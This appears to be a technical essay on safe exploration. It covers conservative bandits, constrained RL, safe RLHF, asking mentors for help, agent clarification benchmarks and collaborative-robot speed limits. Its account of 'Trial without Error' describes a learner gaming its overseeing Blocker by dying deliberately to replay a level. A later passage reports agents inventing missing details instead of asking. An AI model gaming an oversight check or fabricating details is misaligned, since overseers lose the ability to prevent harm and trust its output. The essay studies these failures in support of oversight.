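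$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every } t,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's success rate, $\mu_{I_s}$ is the success rate of the action the learner chose in case $s$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's performance that the supervisor is willing to risk. The words "for every $t$" matter. A learner that only had to meet the limit by the end of the year could run all its trials in January.

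If the baseline succeeds 90% of the time and $\alpha$ is 5%, the learner must average at least 0.855 expected successes per case. Each case it handles the usual way brings 0.9, which is 0.045 above the minimum. An untried method might fail every time, so the learner has to count a trial as zero, which is 0.855 below the minimum. It needs 19 ordinary cases to build up enough surplus to cover that, so the first trial comes at case 20. By case 200 the learner can have run ten trials. If all ten fail, the other 190 cases bring 171 expected successes, which is exactly 0.855 × 200. In general, when trials might all fail, the learner may run one for every $1/\alpha$ cases, whatever the baseline's success rate.

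Each trial uses less of the budget as evidence builds that the new method works. Suppose the learner finishes its hundredth trial at case 2,000, and the results justify confidence that the new method succeeds at least 80% of the time. Those 100 trials now count as 80 successes instead of none, which puts 80 back into the budget. Each further trial uses only 0.055, so the learner could run more than 1,400 in a row. If the lowest plausible success rate rises above 85.5%, trials use none of the budget. If poor results bring the highest plausible rate below 90%, the learner drops the method.

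Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm stays within the limit with high probability. The limit adds regret in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so halving $\alpha$ roughly doubles the added regret. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding whom to protect, because a smaller $\alpha$ spares people now but may lead to more errors for people later.

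A learner that follows the rule exactly will sometimes appear to break it, because the rule concerns expected results. In the example with ten failed trials, luck alone would leave the actual number of successes below 171 more than 40% of the time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits actual results instead, which is easier to audit but counts bad luck against the learner. With the usual version, an auditor should count the trials and check the learner's estimates rather than rely on the number of failures.

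Supervisors rarely know the baseline's success rate exactly, either. A cautious learner might then assume the worst about the new action and the best about the baseline, but this can count the same uncertainty twice and even lead the learner to reject an action identical to the baseline. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, estimates the difference between the two success rates directly. In one set of simulations with varied past data, this reduced the share of cases in which the learner went back to the baseline from 88.2% to 19.4%. Re-evaluating old trials as new evidence arrived reduced it to 0.5%. All these versions stayed within the error limit, which suggests that much of the earlier caution was unnecessary.

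Some assistants learn by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. The safe fallback would be to show the baseline's answer twice, but the person's choice would then be random and teach the learner nothing. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, instead pair the baseline's answer with an uncertain one and score the pair by the better of the two. That seems fair for film recommendations, where people can ignore the worse suggestion, but is much less fair for medical questions, where the person asking may not know which answer is wrong.

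### Five per cent of what?

Supervisors should be careful with a limit set as a percentage of successes lost, because it can allow a much larger percentage increase in failures, especially when people already do the job well. If people succeed 90% of the time, allowing a 5% loss of successes lets failures rise from 10% to 14.5%, which is 45% more failures. If they succeed 99% of the time, the same limit lets failures rise from 1% to almost 6%.

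Stating the limit in failures is safer. If the supervisor with the 90% baseline allows 5% more failures, the failure rate can be at most 10.5%, and the first trial that might fail completely comes at case 180 instead of case 20.

A percentage limit also allows more errors as the system serves more people. At $\alpha$ = 5%, a system that handles a million cases may run 50,000 trials and cause 45,000 extra failures, although it probably learned what it needed long before that. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the total expected loss to an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of cases, so each additional case adds less to the allowance than the one before. A supervisor can get most of this benefit more simply by also capping the total number of trials and requiring a review before anyone raises the cap.

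All of these calculations assume that a trial can reduce the number of successes by at most one. As Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn*, baseline limits generally rely on a known bound on the damage from any single step, so they can't account for an action that might kill someone.

### Keeping harm out of the score

The bandit rule combines all outcomes into a single score. Suppose an assistant earns one point for each request it resolves and loses 100 for each privacy breach. A change that resolves 150 more requests and causes one more breach then raises its score. Zhao warns against representing firm clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because a system that maximises its score can violate them when it gains enough points elsewhere.

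A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It describes a series of decisions in which each action affects the next situation, and it records harm separately from reward, under its own ceiling. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic version as

$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le \xi,$$

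where $V_r$ is the expected total reward, $V_c$ is the expected total harm and $\xi$ is the ceiling. Once the assistant reaches the ceiling, no number of resolved requests can buy another breach. A supervisor can also set several ceilings, such as one for breaches and one for urgent messages that the assistant overlooks.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learner can stay within a limit on harm while it is still learning. The method starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each action, the learner adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if it takes the action and then lets the cautious policy finish. If the total would reach the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps every learning episode within the limit with a probability the supervisor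 chooses. The assumptions include a trustworthy estimate of what the learner doesn't yet know, which is hard to get for situations unlike any in its data.

A numerical limit on errors can take several forms, some of which protect people much better than others. A system that handles 1,000 cases a week might harm nobody in 99 weeks out of 100 and harm everyone in the remaining week.

| Form of limit | Example | Does this system pass? |
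|---|---|---|
| On average | An average of at most 10 harms a week | Yes, with exactly 10 |
| With high probability | At most 10 harms in at least 99% of weeks | Yes |
| On average at every step | At most a 1% chance of harm in each case | Yes, if nobody can tell beforehand which week will be the bad one |
| With certainty at every step | No case may cause harm | No |

The third form stops a learner from making few errors until Thursday and then using up the week's allowance on Friday. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the baseline rule this way, requiring each single choice to reach $(1-\alpha)$ of the baseline. Under that rule, a learner can't use earlier good results to offset a risky trial, so it can never try a method that might fail completely.

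A supervisor can guard against a disastrous week without demanding certainty by setting a very low limit on the expected number of harms. The chance that at least one harm occurs is never greater than the expected number of harms, so an expected 0.01 harms a week means at most a 1% chance of any harm that week. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this conversion in how its robots count harms. The limit can be stricter than the supervisor asked for, which is welcome to people who worry about rare disasters. A system that harms 100 people in one week out of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of a bad week, but it fails the 0.01 limit because its expected number of harms is 0.1 a week.

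Learning takes longer when the ceiling is strict. Liu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compares learners that may end up slightly over the ceiling with learners that may not. The strict version needs roughly $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many practice episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\zeta$ is how far below the ceiling the safest possible policy can stay. If $H$ is 10, that means about 25 times as many episodes when $\zeta$ is 2, and about 10,000 times as many when $\zeta$ is 0.1. A supervisor who sets the ceiling barely above the safest policy's error level may leave the learner almost no way to improve.

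### A guarantee for learning from human feedback

Developers often train language models by asking people to judge their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some forms of it require the finished model to meet minimum standards of harmlessness. But the model may fall below them during training, when people also see its answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present a method that keeps every version of the model within the standards, including the slightly altered versions used to test which changes help.

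At each update, raters first judge whether the current model's answers meet each standard. From this the method estimates the margin, meaning how far the model is above the minimum, and subtracts an allowance for error. Raters then compare the current model's answers with those of the altered versions, which shows which changes make the model more helpful or more harmless. Finally, the method changes the model to increase

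$$B(\theta)=V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta)-b_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $V_r$ for its average helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ for its average harmlessness on standard $i$, $b_i$ for the minimum, and $\eta$ for the weight of the safety terms. As a margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no gain in helpfulness can offset reaching the minimum. The method also keeps each change small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half at once.

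Chen and colleagues prove that the probability that every version stays within all the limits is at least $1-T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the chance that the estimates in any one update are too far off. To be 95% sure over 300 updates, a developer needs a $\delta$ of about 0.00017 and enough judgements to justify that value.

The proof requires a starting model that already meets every standard by some margin. The model's behaviour must change smoothly as its parameters change, and the developer must know how raters' answers depend on the true quality of what they read. When the model is close to breaking one or more standards, there must also be some change that moves it further from breaking any of them. This last condition could fail if avoiding rude answers always made the model more likely to leak private data. The assumption about raters is probably the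 most doubtful, because people who miss a subtle kind of harm will miss it in every version they read.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, adjusting only eight numbers. Over 300 updates, none of the versions produced by the new method fell below the standard, while 43.5% of those produced by an older method did. The new method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 and the older one raised it to 2.94, so keeping the model safe during training reduced the improvement by about a third.

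These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The test used a $\delta$ of 0.1 and 300 updates, for which the formula gives a guaranteed probability of 1 − 30. This is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The raters were also simulated. At the test's settings, one run uses about 157 million simulated judgements, far more than a developer could collect from people. For the full guarantee, halving the gap to the best possible model multiplies the leading term in the number of judgements by 256.

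The standard applies to the average over all prompts, so a version can meet it and still give one person a dangerous answer.

### What the limits miss

Severity is the easiest gap to narrow. A clinic could count one point for a wasted journey and 50 for a delay that makes an illness worse, and set a monthly limit of 100 points. One serious delay would then use half the monthly limit, even if hundreds of other bookings went smoothly. But two serious delays would still count the same as 100 wasted journeys, and somebody has to choose the number 50. Zhao recommends testing whether small changes in such weights lead to very different behaviour. If they do, the clinic hasn't yet decided how much worse one error is than another.

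Setting a separate limit for each kind of error prevents one kind from being traded for another. The clinic can allow 20 wasted journeys a month and no serious delays, so that a month without wasted journeys does not make a delay acceptable. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) applies the same idea over time by counting only the shortfalls, so a learner cannot make up for a severe violation by being overcautious afterwards. Zhao suggests that a limit on expected harm may not be enough for rare and severe harms, and that clinicians may have to block particular actions.

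A limit relative to a baseline is only as good as the baseline. If the clinic's staff give 40% of urgent patients an appointment too late, an assistant that does almost as well is still bad. The clinic needs an absolute minimum standard too, and if its staff don't meet that standard, the clinic should fix this before it lets anyone experiment. Zhao also describes how past unfairness can sustain itself. Giving a group less care reduces the group's recorded benefit, which then seems to justify giving it less care in future.

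Harms that nobody measures don't count toward a numerical limit. A hospital that rewards short stays may discharge patients too early, and its figures will improve unless it records what happens to those patients at home. A patient who gives up on the booking assistant and never calls again may be counted as having no complaints. Supervisors can phone a random sample of patients, including those who stopped replying, and compare what they hear with the assistant's figures. This won't find every harm, but it doesn't depend on the assistant detecting its own failures.

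An overall limit can still let failures fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose 20 of the clinic's next 200 patients need an interpreter, and the assistant runs all ten of its permitted trials on them. If every trial fails, the success rate in this group falls from 90% to 45%, but the overall rate is still 85.5% and the clinic has stayed within its limit. A separate 5% limit for each group would allow one trial among these 20 patients and nine among the other 180.

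With this protection, the assistant might keep serving the group badly for longer, because it would need 2,000 patients overall to complete ten trials with people who need an interpreter. Small groups also give noisy results, so a clinic learns very little from seeing no difference between groups after a few dozen cases. The clinic might do better to let the assistant practise on simulated conversations with interpreters, and to have a human watch the few real trials closely.

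Limits for each person work better as counts than as percentages. Under a 5% limit, someone with weekly appointments could face two trials a year, while someone who comes twice a year wouldn't face one for a decade. A cap of one trial per person per year is easier to explain and stops the assistant from experimenting repeatedly on its most frequent patients, who are often the sickest.

Even so, the one trial may go wrong, and serving 199 others within the limit does not help the patient who missed a scan. But the clinic can use the limit to estimate, before it starts, how much harm to prepare for. Ten trials in 200 cases mean up to nine extra failures on average, so the clinic can decide whether it has the staff to correct nine bookings and the money to compensate nine people.

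## Deciding when the system must hold back or ask for help

A clinic can accept some wrong bookings from an AI system because its staff can correct them. Setting an error limit isn't enough for fatal prescriptions, since a limit of one death in a thousand cases still allows that death. To avoid even the first irreparable error, the system has to hold back or ask someone who knows better.

### Why learning theory assumes that errors can be repaired

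Most algorithms with a proven limit on regret learn what works by trying every kind of action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the assumptions that make this acceptable. Some proofs assume the learner returns to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a video game. Others assume that it can get from any situation to any other, so it can always get back. In bandit problems, it is enough to limit how bad one result can be. If no mistake loses more than 100 points, ten mistakes lose at most 1,000, which hardly affects the average over a million cases.

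A less obvious version of the assumption is to judge the learner only from its current position. By that measure, a learner that has crashed its car incurs no further regret, because no driver could do better with the wrecked car.

Without such assumptions, thorough exploration is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might be best, so every possible event eventually either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action gives almost perfect rewards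 forever, and it doesn't establish how long the agent will last.

The underlying difficulty is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and neither can be undone. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, so it has to guess. More time and computing power don't help. Any guarantee therefore requires something extra, such as prior knowledge of what is dangerous, a safe fallback or somebody to ask.

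### Acting only near familiar cases

In Liaw and Plaut's setup, the learner can act on each case using a method it already has, or fall back on abstaining, which always scores zero. Acting can gain at most one point but lose any amount. If the learner abstains, it doesn't see what acting would have done. Numbers describe each case, so the learner can measure how far a case is from the most familiar kind, where the method is known to work. The score for acting changes by at most $L$ points per unit of this distance.

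Their first theorem is that a learner that always acts on its first case can have infinite expected regret. Suppose half of all cases are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8 and so on, and acting at distance $d$ scores $1-d$. Each kind of case adds one to the average distance (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8), and there are infinitely many kinds, so the expected loss is infinite. Abstaining for the first few cases doesn't help if the learner then acts regardless of distance. Real harms are finite, but rare and very unfamiliar cases can still account for most of the expected damage.

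The second theorem shows that caution fails when every case is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, all at distance 1,000, with $L = 1$. Acting might gain 1 point every time or lose 999 every time, and the learner can't tell which without acting. Acting even once risks losing 999 points, but never acting may mean missing 1,000. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected regret is about 500 whether or not the learner acts, or half a point per case. If the number of cases and their distance grow together, the average regret per case doesn't fall.

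Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar kind of case and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small boxes and acts in each box until the results there show that acting does harm, even on the most favourable reading. It then stops acting in that box for good. For $T$ cases, each described by $n$ numbers, the expected regret is at most

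$$C\left[(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{1-1/(n+2)}\,(L+\sigma^2) + qT\right],$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $T$, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the results and $q$ is the share of cases outside the boundary. The first term covers learning inside the boundary, and the second covers the gains missed outside it. Regret per case falls towards zero as $T$ grows, provided the cases come independently from one unchanging source. The learner also has to know $L$ and $\sigma$ in advance.

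The guarantee is too weak for most practical uses. If each case is described by ten numbers and there are a million cases, $T^{11/12}$ is about 316,000, and the logarithms raise the bound far above the number of cases.

Another problem is that the boundary, at distance $\ln T$, moves outward as the number of cases $T$ grows. The distance is 6.9 for a thousand cases and 13.8 for a million, so a learner that expects more work may take greater risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if $T$ is large enough. But a patient's death doesn't become less serious when the system serves more people, so a supervisor who borrows the idea should set the boundary by the worst harm possible inside it, however many cases the system will handle.

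### What a mentor makes possible

A learner that abstains doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted. It can learn more from a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do in that case. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each action some chance of avoiding catastrophe and scores the learner by the product of these chances. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each case has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without a catastrophe. Because low average risk isn't enough, Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the learner's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero.

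"Local generalisation" is the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one case is nearly as safe in a very similar case. Even under this assumption, one can prove that a learner that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of cases can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

To see why, we can imagine a million cases spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, with no pattern from one stretch to the next. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 stretches, so it chooses the risky action in about 450,000 cases. With $L = 1$, each of these choices has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

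The solution is to assume that the mentor's behaviour has a pattern that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. (Technically, the set of rules the mentor might be following must have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary combinations of answers the rules could fit. With VC dimension, the cases also mustn't be too concentrated.) The learner then imitates the mentor, but asks for help at random now and then to correct its imitation, and also whenever the present case is too far from any case in which the mentor took the action the learner is considering. The random questions keep the number of mistakes down, while the questions about unfamiliar cases make each remaining mistake less dangerous. Together, they bring both the total extra risk and the share of cases in which the learner asks for help towards zero.

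The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to learners that must also do useful work, in settings where each action affects what happens next. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so a learner that gets stuck in a bad situation the mentor would have avoided is not excused for doing as well as possible from there. Over time, the learner's average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks questions less often. But both the number of questions and the regret (the total shortfall from the mentor's performance) may grow as fast as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of cases and $n$ is how many numbers describe each case. For a million cases, that is about 32,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$. The learner also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar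 cases, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers many possible models of the world and gives each a probability. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It asks a mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to outperform this plan by a large enough margin, or when every plan might earn nothing. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

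It also probably avoids causing anything that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it what to avoid. Take any event that a computer could recognise with limited time and memory. Among the agent's models is one that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model while the event hasn't happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and either chooses something else or asks. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

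$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is its initial belief in the true model and $c_E$ is the relative weight of the model that predicts disaster. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 99.999%. The agent is impossible to run in realistic settings, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long it takes to reach the mentor's level. The theorem also covers good events, so a medical version would leave the first use of a new cure to its mentor.

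In both approaches, the learner's safety depends on how safely the mentor acts. The mentor doesn't have to be the best possible, but must be available when the learner asks for help and must almost never cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task. However, the mentor only has to demonstrate a safe action, which is easier than judging whether the learner's action is safe because, as Cohen and Hutter point out, people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never take themselves.

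### A human who watches every move

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the harder arrangement, in which a human judges every action. The researchers trained systems to play three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced forbidden moves with safe ones. They then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the human.

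In Pong and Space Invaders, the learners with oversight caused no catastrophes and still played well, while those without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level without any oversight. The learner had found that dying at the right moment let it replay the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, so the learner went to the top right corner, a position unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames.

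Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but the learners never stopped causing them. In Pong, a learner that had mastered the game still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games while it was learning, and about 3 once its learning was switched off. It seems to have needed occasional catastrophes to keep learning to avoid them. A good record is therefore not enough reason to remove a safeguard from a system that is still learning.

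The human labour was manageable only because the learner attempted catastrophes often at first. The Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes in Pong. The learner attempted one every 166 observations, and the human took 0.8 seconds over each observation, so collecting the examples took about four and a half hours. A learner that had already practised elsewhere might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. For a more complicated game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated at least a year. Provoking mistakes in a simulation would be quicker and would hurt nobody.

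The catastrophes were also unusually easy to prevent, because the human could always step in at the last moment. But in medicine, the decisive mistake may happen hours before anyone sees its effects. More recent robotics research, such as *UniIntervene++* (2026), uses a second learning program to time interventions and keeps human takeover as a backup.

### Whether language models know when to ask

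If nobody can watch everything, the system has to notice when it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they removed or obscured three to five essential details, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be, so that no agent could finish without asking about all of them. A language model played the human and answered only questions about one of those details. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

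| Model | Kind of task | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
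| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The share of tasks solved understates how well the agents ask questions, because an agent fails the whole task if it misses one detail. A real colleague might also respond helpfully to a vague question. But even the best agent failed to ask about nearly 40% of the missing details. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

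Agents also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which time an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Making agents ask all their questions at the start wouldn't solve this. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 see only the description of a database task, its questions covered 11% of the missing details, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

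*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and another in which ten models asked too little, a problem that grew as conversations went on. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which covers 48 tasks with varying amounts of information, the same change to the surrounding software could help one model and hurt another. A supervisor should therefore test the model together with the software they plan to use.

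Telling a model to ask when unsure may not be enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to do this either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Its training method rewards a question if the reply makes the right answer more likely, and separately rewards asking only when the request is ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

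### The price of a question

Suppose a receptionist needs two minutes to answer an assistant's question and eight minutes to correct a wrong routine booking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when the assistant should ask. If it is right with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average, where $c_e$ is the cost of an error, and asking costs $c_q$. It should therefore ask whenever

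$$p < 1-\frac{c_q}{c_e}.$$

With these figures, the assistant should ask when it is less than 75% sure. If the clinic considers a wrong urgent booking as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, the threshold rises to 99.9%. If an error is irreparable and no amount of saved time would justify it, the threshold reaches 100%, and the assistant must always ask.

The formula assumes that the human is always right. If the receptionist is right only 95% of the time, asking still leaves a 5% chance of error, so the threshold for routine bookings falls from 75% to 70%.

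The formula also leaves out what the system learns from the answer. An assistant that is 90% sure about a routine booking should act, because a guess wastes 0.8 minutes on average and a question takes two. But if the same question will come up 50 times and nobody would notice a wrong guess, guessing wastes 40 minutes on average, while asking once and storing the answer still takes two. Questions are therefore more useful early on, and more useful about rules than about one-off details.

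Needless questions waste a supervisor's time, and a supervisor who gets fifty a day may start approving them without reading them. Training can make this worse if it rewards a model for asking questions even when they aren't useful. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much an agent's performance improves per question, and a clinic could track the same figure.

The main difficulty with the rule is that models' estimates of their own accuracy are unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models' estimates, inferred from how often they requested help, averaged between 76% and 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The models also differed widely in how readily they requested help. GPT-5-mini did so about half the time when it had a 53% chance of being right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so about half the time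 when its chance was 91%.

Telling models that an error was four times as bad as a question helped most when they could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini then made the right choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. Fine-tuning another model on worked examples brought it to almost 100%, but each case stated the prediction's likely accuracy. The model had learned to do the arithmetic but not how reliable it was. When the likely accuracy wasn't given, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

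### What triggers a question, and what happens while nobody answers

For routine bookings, it is reasonable for the system to ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold, because the difference between 70% and 80% sure doesn't matter much. A threshold is a poor safeguard for prescriptions, because no model tested so far can reliably distinguish 99% from 99.9% certainty. Where errors would be serious, the type of action should determine whether the system asks, however confident it is, and software outside the model can enforce this.

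Other triggers can catch cases this list misses. If a required detail such as a date of birth is missing, the system should ask for it rather than invent it. The system should also ask when a case is unlike those in its records, although detectors of unfamiliar cases make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent keep updating its estimate of success as it works and hand over when the estimate falls too low. In simulations, this failed when the estimates were badly calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds that a question should be able to change what the agent does, so an assistant has no reason to ask if it would book the same room whatever the answer.

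The clinic should also have a human check a random sample of the cases in which the assistant did not ask for help, because otherwise nobody would notice when it is confident but wrong. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithms serve a similar purpose.

Asking for help is only useful if somebody answers in time. Saunders and colleagues suggest that for some tasks the system can block a doubtful action and let a human judge it later. This works for a refund, which can wait until morning, but not for a car on a motorway or a message about chest pain. The theory treats abstaining as harmless, but in a clinic it often isn't. The system should never take the lack of a reply as permission to act, so before it starts work, its supervisors should decide for each task how long a question may wait, who gets it next and what the system does in the meantime.

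If a patient writes at three in the morning to ask for an appointment and the assistant can't tell whether it is urgent, it can hold the earliest free slot, which staff can release later, and tell the patient when a person will confirm it. If the message mentions chest pain, the assistant should give the emergency number at once and alert whoever is on call. A wrong guess then leads to little more than an empty slot or an unnecessary call.

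## Letting robots and vehicles learn near people

A robot arm that has started to swing can't wait for a person's answer, as an AI assistant in a clinic can when it holds a doubtful booking. If the swing is a mistake, the arm may hit a co-worker or a bystander before anyone reacts. Engineers therefore cap the physical harm that any movement can do and let the robot learn within that cap. An error limit, by contrast, controls how often a learner does badly.

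The speed cap has to apply no matter what the robot has learned, so it belongs in a separate safety controller that the learning program can't change. If the learning program commands 2 metres per second and the cap is 0.5, the arm moves at 0.5.

### How pain thresholds become speed limits

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, robots that keep contact force and pressure within that specification's limits can work without a fence.

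According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the new edition kept these limits. They come partly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the force at which pain began. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives the limit for fingers as 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limits are at least twice as high for contact that lasts less than half a second.

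The 2016 specification limits pressure as well as force, because an edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force. For the back of the hand, it allows about 190 newtons per square centimetre in sustained contact. A corner touching only a quarter of a square centimetre reaches that pressure at less than 50 newtons, well below the force limit.

A controller needs a speed, which it can set before the contact happens. Zanella and colleagues derive it by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring, the flesh, between them. The robot hits, the spring compresses, and at the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy they have lost by then is stored in the spring. If the force in the spring must not exceed $F_{\max}$, the highest permissible impact speed is

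$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}},$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the flesh, $m_R$ the effective mass of the robot and $m_H$ the effective mass of the body part.

Suppose an arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 2-kilogram load. The specification counts half the moving parts plus the load, which makes 12 kilograms. With its values for the human body, the formula gives these speeds for a brief impact:

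| Body part | Sustained force limit | Brief force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.61 m/s |

The arm may hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest. The force limit is the same and the chest is softer, but a hand is light and gets knocked out of the way. A hand that is flat on a table can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating it as infinitely heavy, which the specification doesn't explicitly do. Combined with the limit for sustained contact, this lowers the permissible speed from 1.35 to 0.15 m/s. A robot that learns a shortcut close to the tabletop could therefore crush a hand at a speed that would be harmless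 if the hand were free to move.

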